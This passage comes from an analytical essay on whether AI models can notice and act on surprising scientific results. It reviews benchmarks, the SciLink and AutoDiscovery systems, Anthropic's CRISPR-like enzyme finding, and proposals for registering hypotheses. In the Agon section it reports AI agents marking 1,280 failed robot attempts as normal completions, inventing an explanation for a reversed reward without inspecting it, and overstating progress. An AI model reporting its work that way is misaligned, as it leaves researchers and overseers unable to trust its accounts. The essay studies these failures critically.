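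Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, so the models had the same evidence but could no longer recognize the genes. They now followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and were about as accurate as before on the original data. So the models could already analyse the data, but their knowledge of the genes had interfered with their use of it. The codes may also have removed other useful or misleading clues, but the effect is large and the GPT models showed it too.

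The usual way of scoring such tests can make this worse. A benchmark that has only the original answer marks a model wrong for following the reversed evidence. Two language models that Zhang and Li used as judges made the same mistake, even though they could see a summary of the analysis. Training on such scores would reward models for giving the expected answer whatever the data showed.

### Explaining a surprise and judging its value

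All the failures described so far concern the first two steps of a discovery or a model's willingness to act on what it has found. Recognizing that a result is valuable takes a different ability. A model that caught every stuck sensor and false result might still record an antibiotic's effect as real but bad for yield, and miss its value.

In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists in six fields to collect 26 problems. Each begins with an observation that challenges current understanding, so the model doesn't have to notice the surprise itself. In one problem, the model has to explain how the ice in Antarctic ice shelves flows. It can run experiments in a simulator and must submit an explanation and a program that makes predictions. Geng and colleagues score the predictions and check the explanation against questions from experts, such as whether it accounts for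 ice deforming differently when stretched and when compressed.

GPT-6 Astra's predictions scored 47.4%, almost as high as the 48.8% for predictions based on human scientists' explanations. But its own explanations answered only 29.4% of the experts' questions, compared with 69.7% for the human ones. Claude Fable 5.1 made equally accurate predictions and answered 42.4% of the questions. As with the orbit network, accurate predictions did not guarantee a useful explanation, even from models with very broad knowledge.

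The gap probably overstates the human advantage. Each model had four hours and one graphics processor per problem, while the human score reflects published research. The experts also drew some of their questions from that research, so the human explanations were bound to answer many of them. More importantly for serendipity, the test identified the observation as significant from the start, and experts had decided in advance which insights counted.

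The most ambitious part of *DISCERN* comes closer to testing whether a model can judge significance. The researchers asked a model what it expected to find, then showed it evidence that conflicted with that expectation and invited it to propose a hypothesis. They gave credit for novelty if the model suggested a specific mechanism and an experiment that could distinguish that mechanism from an error. Three other models criticized each proposal over three rounds before the final scoring.

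Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92% of the cases where the evidence conflicted with its expectation, while GPT-6 Astra always declined to. Across all the models, 47% of the 94 hypotheses received no credit for novelty and 31% received at least two thirds of the maximum. In some cases the researchers had altered the data to create the conflict, so a model that suspected an error and declined was not necessarily wrong. Astra usually gave a reason for declining, but a model that always declines would miss a real discovery.

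Even this does not measure whether a model can recognize a valuable result. Huang and colleagues did not check whether any hypothesis would lead to a useful experiment, and the evidence and the hypotheses concerned the same field. The argument that discovery requires general understanding is about the ability to recognize a result whose value lies in a distant field. None of these tests plants such a result and checks whether a model points it out.

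In principle, an experimenter could ask a model to improve a yield and put two anomalies in the data, equally unusual and equally repeatable. One would be useful for something unrelated to the task, like the toxic protein that turns out to be an antibiotic, and the other would be useless. The test would measure whether the model reports the useful one without prompting and ranks it above the other. Specialists in the field could take the same test with a list from an anomaly detector, and their proposals could be compared directly with the model's.

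Suitable cases would be hard to find. A model that has read about penicillin can recognize a similar case without any general ability to judge significance, and the 83% accuracy without data in Zhang and Li's study shows how much memory alone can achieve. The test would need enough discoveries made after the model's training to distinguish judgment from luck. It could also include only results whose value someone has already recognized, so it couldn't show whether a model would notice the ones that everyone has missed.

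### Passing weaknesses or a lasting problem?

These results may mean that broad knowledge is not enough to notice and act on surprises. The models had background knowledge of how horsepower affects fuel use and what the genes do, and this knowledge sometimes led them away from the data. People have the same problem. In practice, too, *Agon* (2026) reports "anomaly blindness" in an automated research system.

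The other reading is that these faults are temporary because the technology is young. Performance on bluffbench rose from 9% to 73% in 15 months, and the newer models presumably knew the famous datasets at least as well as the older models did. So strong expectations need not prevent a model from reading a plot correctly. InquiTree, the 25,000-run study and the informal gorilla test all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

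The second reading is more convincing for noticing surprises than for revising conclusions. In Zhang and Li's tests, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models in any of these studies, followed reversed evidence in only 59% of runs, while the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 72%. With so few models, the difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that the problem disappears as models improve. *DISCERN* and *EurekaBench* also found large weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra. Broad knowledge is currently not enough, though that could change quickly.

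Neither interpretation settles whether broad knowledge is necessary. The failure of broad models on a test does not show that narrow ones would succeed, and none of these tests compared a general model with a specialist using a narrow tool.

Models followed the evidence better when they could not see the gene names. Couch and Altman likewise found that models read misleading plots reliably when they could not see the earlier conversation and were told to ignore the axis labels. A laboratory could therefore have one program examine the unlabeled numbers, then ask a general model or a specialist what the confirmed anomalies might mean. An ordinary anomaly detector already works like the first program, so narrow tools could be useful even in a laboratory that has general AI.

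However, removing the labels hides some anomalies, such as the cloudy well without yeast, that only someone who knows what the data represent can recognize. A laboratory that wanted to catch both kinds would have to examine its data twice, once with the labels and once without.

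## General AI systems in use: searching for surprising results

In the Hubble and collider searches, software ranked the candidates and people decided which mattered. Several groups have since given part of that decision to a language model, which can search the literature, predict how a result should come out and suggest what to do next.

### Comparing an image with the literature

*Operationalizing Serendipity* presents SciLink, a system that works on data from microscopes and spectrometers. A language model chooses specialized programs to analyse the data, such as a neural network that locates every atom in an image. It then turns their measurements into short claims that further evidence could refute. SciLink's developers used specialized models for the measurements because general models can be slow and inaccurate at this task.

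SciLink rewrites each claim as a question, such as whether anyone has observed a particular defect in a particular material, and a second agent searches published papers for the answer. A third agent scores the claim's novelty from 1 to 5. Textbook knowledge gets a 1, a previously reported finding gets a 2, a partly new one gets a 3, and a discovery that challenges established theory gets a 5. SciLink can then recommend another measurement or prepare a simulation that calculates a material's properties from the arrangement of its atoms.

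The developers demonstrated SciLink on three datasets. In an image of a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, it found rows of missing sulphur atoms, a finding that scored 2. In a disordered sheet of graphene oxide, it linked regions of high current to leftover oxygen or defects. After a human expert told it to consider wrinkles, it added a claim that they also affect the current. Both claims scored 3. Its claims about the light from a thin film of organic semiconductor scored 2, but it recommended a finer scan of the film's bright spots in case their detailed structure was new.

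These examples show that the stages work together, but not that SciLink can recognize a discovery, which the developers didn't intend them to show. Testing that would require a large amount of new, unpublished data. The developers also warn that the agents sometimes read too much into the data, and that the literature search doesn't cover figures, so a finding previously published only in a figure could look new.

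Novelty is also only part of significance, since a new measurement may be trivial and an old one may be important. In 1964, a search for earlier reports of Penzias and Wilson's noise might have turned up Edward Ohm's measurement and given the noise a novelty score of 2. If SciLink had examined the dead culture in the automated laboratory, it would have checked whether anyone had seen such a protein before, but not who could use one. The second question would be easy to add, but the demonstrations don't test how well the model would answer it.

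### Rewarding a change of mind

Agarwal and colleagues built AutoDiscovery, which searches existing datasets. The user supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, runs the code and interprets the output.

The system measures surprise by sampling the model's beliefs. Before the test, it asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, and the answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. It asks another 30 times after showing the model the results. If the model answers "true" *a* times before the test and *b* times after it, out of *n* each time, the system represents its beliefs as two beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1:

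before: Beta(1 + a, 1 + n − a)

after: Beta(1 + a + b, 1 + 2n − a − b).

The Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the two curves. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the test and 3 times after it. Its average belief falls from 78% (25/32) to 45% (28/62), and the surprise is about 11 bits. AutoDiscovery counts a result as surprising only if the average belief reaches or crosses 50%, as it does here.

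Under this rule, a result for a hypothesis the model leans towards counts only if *a* + *b* is no more than 30. If the model answered "true" all 30 times beforehand, it must answer "false" all 30 times afterwards. Results that contradict its firmest beliefs must therefore pass the strictest test, although they might be the most important. A February 2026 revision lets users give the new evidence more weight and replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one.

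AutoDiscovery uses the surprises to decide what to test next. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, with follow-up hypotheses branching from earlier ones, and scores each branch as

(surprises ÷ visits) + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) ÷ visits).

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the program has hardly explored. The constant C sets the balance between them. In an invented example with C = 1, one branch has produced four surprises in ten visits and another has produced none in two visits. If their parent has had 12 visits, the first branch scores 1.1 and the second 1.6, so the program visits the second branch next. If that branch keeps producing no surprises, its score falls and the program returns to the first.

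Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. Using GPT-4o, it found 5% to 29% more results that were surprising than simpler search methods did, and it found the most on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length, the tree search did no better than always following the most promising branch.

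These counts are of results that surprised the model. To test whether they also surprised people, the researchers had three raters, recruited online, judge each hypothesis. The researchers compared Bayesian surprise with three alternatives, in which the program searched for hypotheses similar to those the model, when prompted, judged surprising, interesting or useful.

| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Average rating for interest (0 to 1) | Average rating for usefulness (0 to 1) |
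|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was by far the best predictor of what would surprise people, but the raters found its results no more interesting or useful than the other results. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that how surprising a result is has little to do with its value.

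The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they needed only a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, not necessarily the subject of the dataset. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Still, the rate was 62% among raters who knew the data best, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

Testing 500 hypotheses on one dataset also brings back the look-elsewhere effect. If 400 are false and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 20 false hypotheses will seem true. Some of these will look surprising because they are wrong. Human checkers found that about 98% of a sample of AutoDiscovery's experiments were valid and that the code followed the plan, but a valid experiment can still produce a false positive by chance, so someone has to test the surprising results on fresh data.

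### What students did with the surprises

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* (2026) describes how ten student teams at the University of Washington used AutoDiscovery for several weeks. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, helped develop the system.

One team was studying how lithium batteries age. AutoDiscovery found a correlation suggesting that routine battery health tests may themselves wear batteries out. This could be a significant anomaly, because it would affect how researchers measure ageing if a controlled experiment confirmed it. Another team found an apparent exception in polymers to an old rule about two methods of estimating an atom's charge, and could find no published explanation. A third team was inserting light-sensitive segments into proteins. AutoDiscovery found a feature that the successful designs shared, and it held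 for every design the team had tested in the laboratory. It also matched a known principle of protein binding.

A team with data on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactors had much less success. About half of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses were illogical, and none was worth pursuing. The system did better with measurements from real reactor experiments, producing about 15 leads that might be worth pursuing. The team blamed the simulated data, because AutoDiscovery measures surprise against a model's predictions about the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, since the polymer data also came from simulations.

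In every project, the students still had to check whether a lead made physical sense, search the literature and decide whether to pursue it. Ai2 reports that the tool required more of their judgment. Ai2 chose the four projects it describes, and none of the leads has yet become an established discovery. AutoDiscovery therefore did much the same job for the students as AnomalyMatch did for astronomers, but it also wrote and tested the hypotheses.

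### When every run looks normal

A system that looks for surprises has an advantage over one that tries to finish a project. *Agon* describes a system of the second kind. Given a short description of a topic, its agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, but the agents reported every attempt as a normal completion.

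An anomaly detector that compared the attempts with one another would also have missed this, because all the attempts failed in the same way. As with the cloudy well that contained no yeast, noticing the problem required knowing what to expect. Very little knowledge was needed here, though. A robot has to touch an object to pick it up, and a rule that flagged any attempt without contact would have caught the problem. The language models' training text presumably included enough about robots for them to learn this, so they probably had the knowledge but failed to use it.

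The same agents accepted videos that showed grippers closing on empty air and objects floating. In another project, a programming error had reversed the reward in a tree search, so the search kept expanding its worst option. When asked why the search performed poorly, the agents made up a plausible explanation based on how such searches explore and never inspected the reward values. They could also be too optimistic, as when they reported that a robot was learning because its training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although it had never succeeded at the task. At other times they dropped an idea after one negative result.

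Agon's developers classify anomaly blindness as a failure that only a human scientist can catch, and no change to the agents' instructions fixed it. But these cases come from thousands of rounds of work in more than ten fields, and the developers don't report how many anomalies the agents caught. The cases therefore show that a general system can miss something obvious, but not how often it does. The developers expect this limit to change as models improve.

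### The case against autonomous AI scientists

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the way developers train and test these systems makes them unsuited to working alone in the natural sciences, and that better models of the present kind will not be enough to change this. They accept that AI is already useful to human scientists.

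They first argue that AI research drifts towards problems with easily measured results, because optimization needs a number. A program can design a battery material that conducts ions well, but someone has to decide whether conductivity is what limits batteries. The automated laboratory that recorded only yield had the same problem.

Their second point is that researchers rarely publish failed experiments or describe how they knew that a curve had the wrong shape. A model that learns from papers misses this knowledge, which helps in telling an error from a discovery. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model chose better conditions for new attempts than experienced chemists did. It was a narrow predictor, so this evidence supports keeping better records as much as building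 broader models.

Third, developers train language models to give answers people like, which pulls the models towards the consensus. To test for this, the researchers gave 12 models about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. For the materials papers, similarity averaged 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from different models to only 3.6. A laboratory that asks a second model whether an anomaly matters may therefore gain little. However, the experiment included no human scientists, who might also propose similar extensions of the same paper.

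Bisht and colleagues argue that most tests reward single correct predictions, while real research requires revising one's views as experimental results come in. They predict that an AI system would discard a battery measurement that disagrees with its simulation, when it should use the disagreement to improve the simulation. Their main evidence is the 25,000-run study by Ríos-García and colleagues, whose percentages may make the problem look worse than it is.

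They illustrate the danger with Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers thought impossible. They suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded it. This is plausible for a system like AutoDiscovery in its original form, which might not have counted the pattern as surprising unless the evidence reversed all of the model's answers. But many human experts also rejected the finding, and Shechtman waited 29 years for a Nobel Prize. The example shows resistance to evidence, which broad knowledge doesn't eliminate in people or machines.

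Bisht and colleagues concede that language models can connect findings in two fields that have little contact, which is the ability the argument for general understanding depends on. They also cite Dunbar for the view that such distant connections are the main reason scientists revise hypotheses, but Dunbar's own counts of analogies at laboratory meetings suggest otherwise.

They leave mathematics out of their argument because a computer can check a proof in seconds. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 also do not test whether the systems can notice the unexpected, because the proofs answered questions that mathematicians had already posed.

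### Odd repeats in the DNA of viruses

The best-known claim that an AI system noticed something unexpected came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the finding on 23 September. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. Anthropic had set up a biology group that spring to see whether general models could speed up such discoveries.

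Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose to study reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Their paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes how Claude agents surveyed the genes around these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Ordinary software for this work sorts its finds by features that researchers have chosen in advance, and experts then search the results for anything those features don't cover. The group wanted to know whether a language model could do some of the experts' searching.

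About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. One of their top candidates was a family of enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. According to the session transcripts, Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly, or "by eye", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Yoon and colleagues also report that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate units, which makes a database error unlikely.

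Some biologists were annoyed by the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) points out that the agents had found a pattern around already known enzymes, not a new kind of sequence. It quotes a widely shared post in which a biologist wrote that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. The harder work is finding out what such a system does and making it do something useful.

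MIT Technology Review reports that critics also pointed to earlier research and accused the company of exaggerating. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the finding was still causing controversy on 8 October.

### Chance observation or directed search?

People directed the search by choosing the enzymes, the database and the goal of finding something unusual, much as Fleming had spent years looking for substances that dissolve bacteria. They hoped to find something like an odd system next to a reverse transcriptase, so the finding doesn't meet Walpole's condition. But Claude may have made the observation that mattered, that the DNA contained repeats, without being told to look for them. A simple program could also find repeated DNA, once someone had thought to look for it.

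Anthropic describes its scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction", and *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) likewise reports that the AI made the discovery mostly on its own. But high-level direction can contribute a lot to a discovery. Reverse transcriptases have already given biologists useful tools, and in bacteria their genes often sit beside partner genes and stretches of DNA that code for RNA. Sending 950 agents to that part of the database therefore already involves a good guess about where to find something interesting.

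It is too early to say who recognized the finding's importance, because nobody knows whether it is important. The agents ranked the family highly, and its resemblance to CRISPR gives biologists a reason to study it. But Anthropic's announcement, as updated on 28 October, still described the system's function as unknown. Much work can remain after someone notices an anomaly. Researchers first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but did not turn CRISPR into a gene-editing tool until 2012.

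The case is good evidence that a general model can notice an anomaly in real data, but weaker evidence about the other steps. It doesn't show that noticing the anomaly required a general model. The knowledge that makes the repeats interesting comes from microbiology, so even a complete success would not test whether a model can recognize value in a distant field.

### Counting what the agents passed over

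A single success in use can show that something is possible, but not how much the system missed. Suppose one system encounters two significant anomalies and another encounters 200, and each catches one. Both developers will announce one discovery, so readers can't tell from the announcements which system missed more.

Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems publicly register every hypothesis before testing it, which a program could do automatically. This would show how many failures preceded each success. Registering people's instructions, including any added along the way, would help outsiders judge how much people had steered the search. But a register of hypotheses would omit anomalies that never led to a hypothesis, such as the 1,280 attempts in which the robot touched nothing.

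To estimate how many significant anomalies the system missed, experts would have to check a random sample of the data it had passed over, without knowing what it had reported. The sample would need to be very large. If experts checked 1,000 random items from an archive of 100 million and found no significant anomaly, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain none. The archive could then hold 300,000 significant anomalies that neither the system nor the experts had found.
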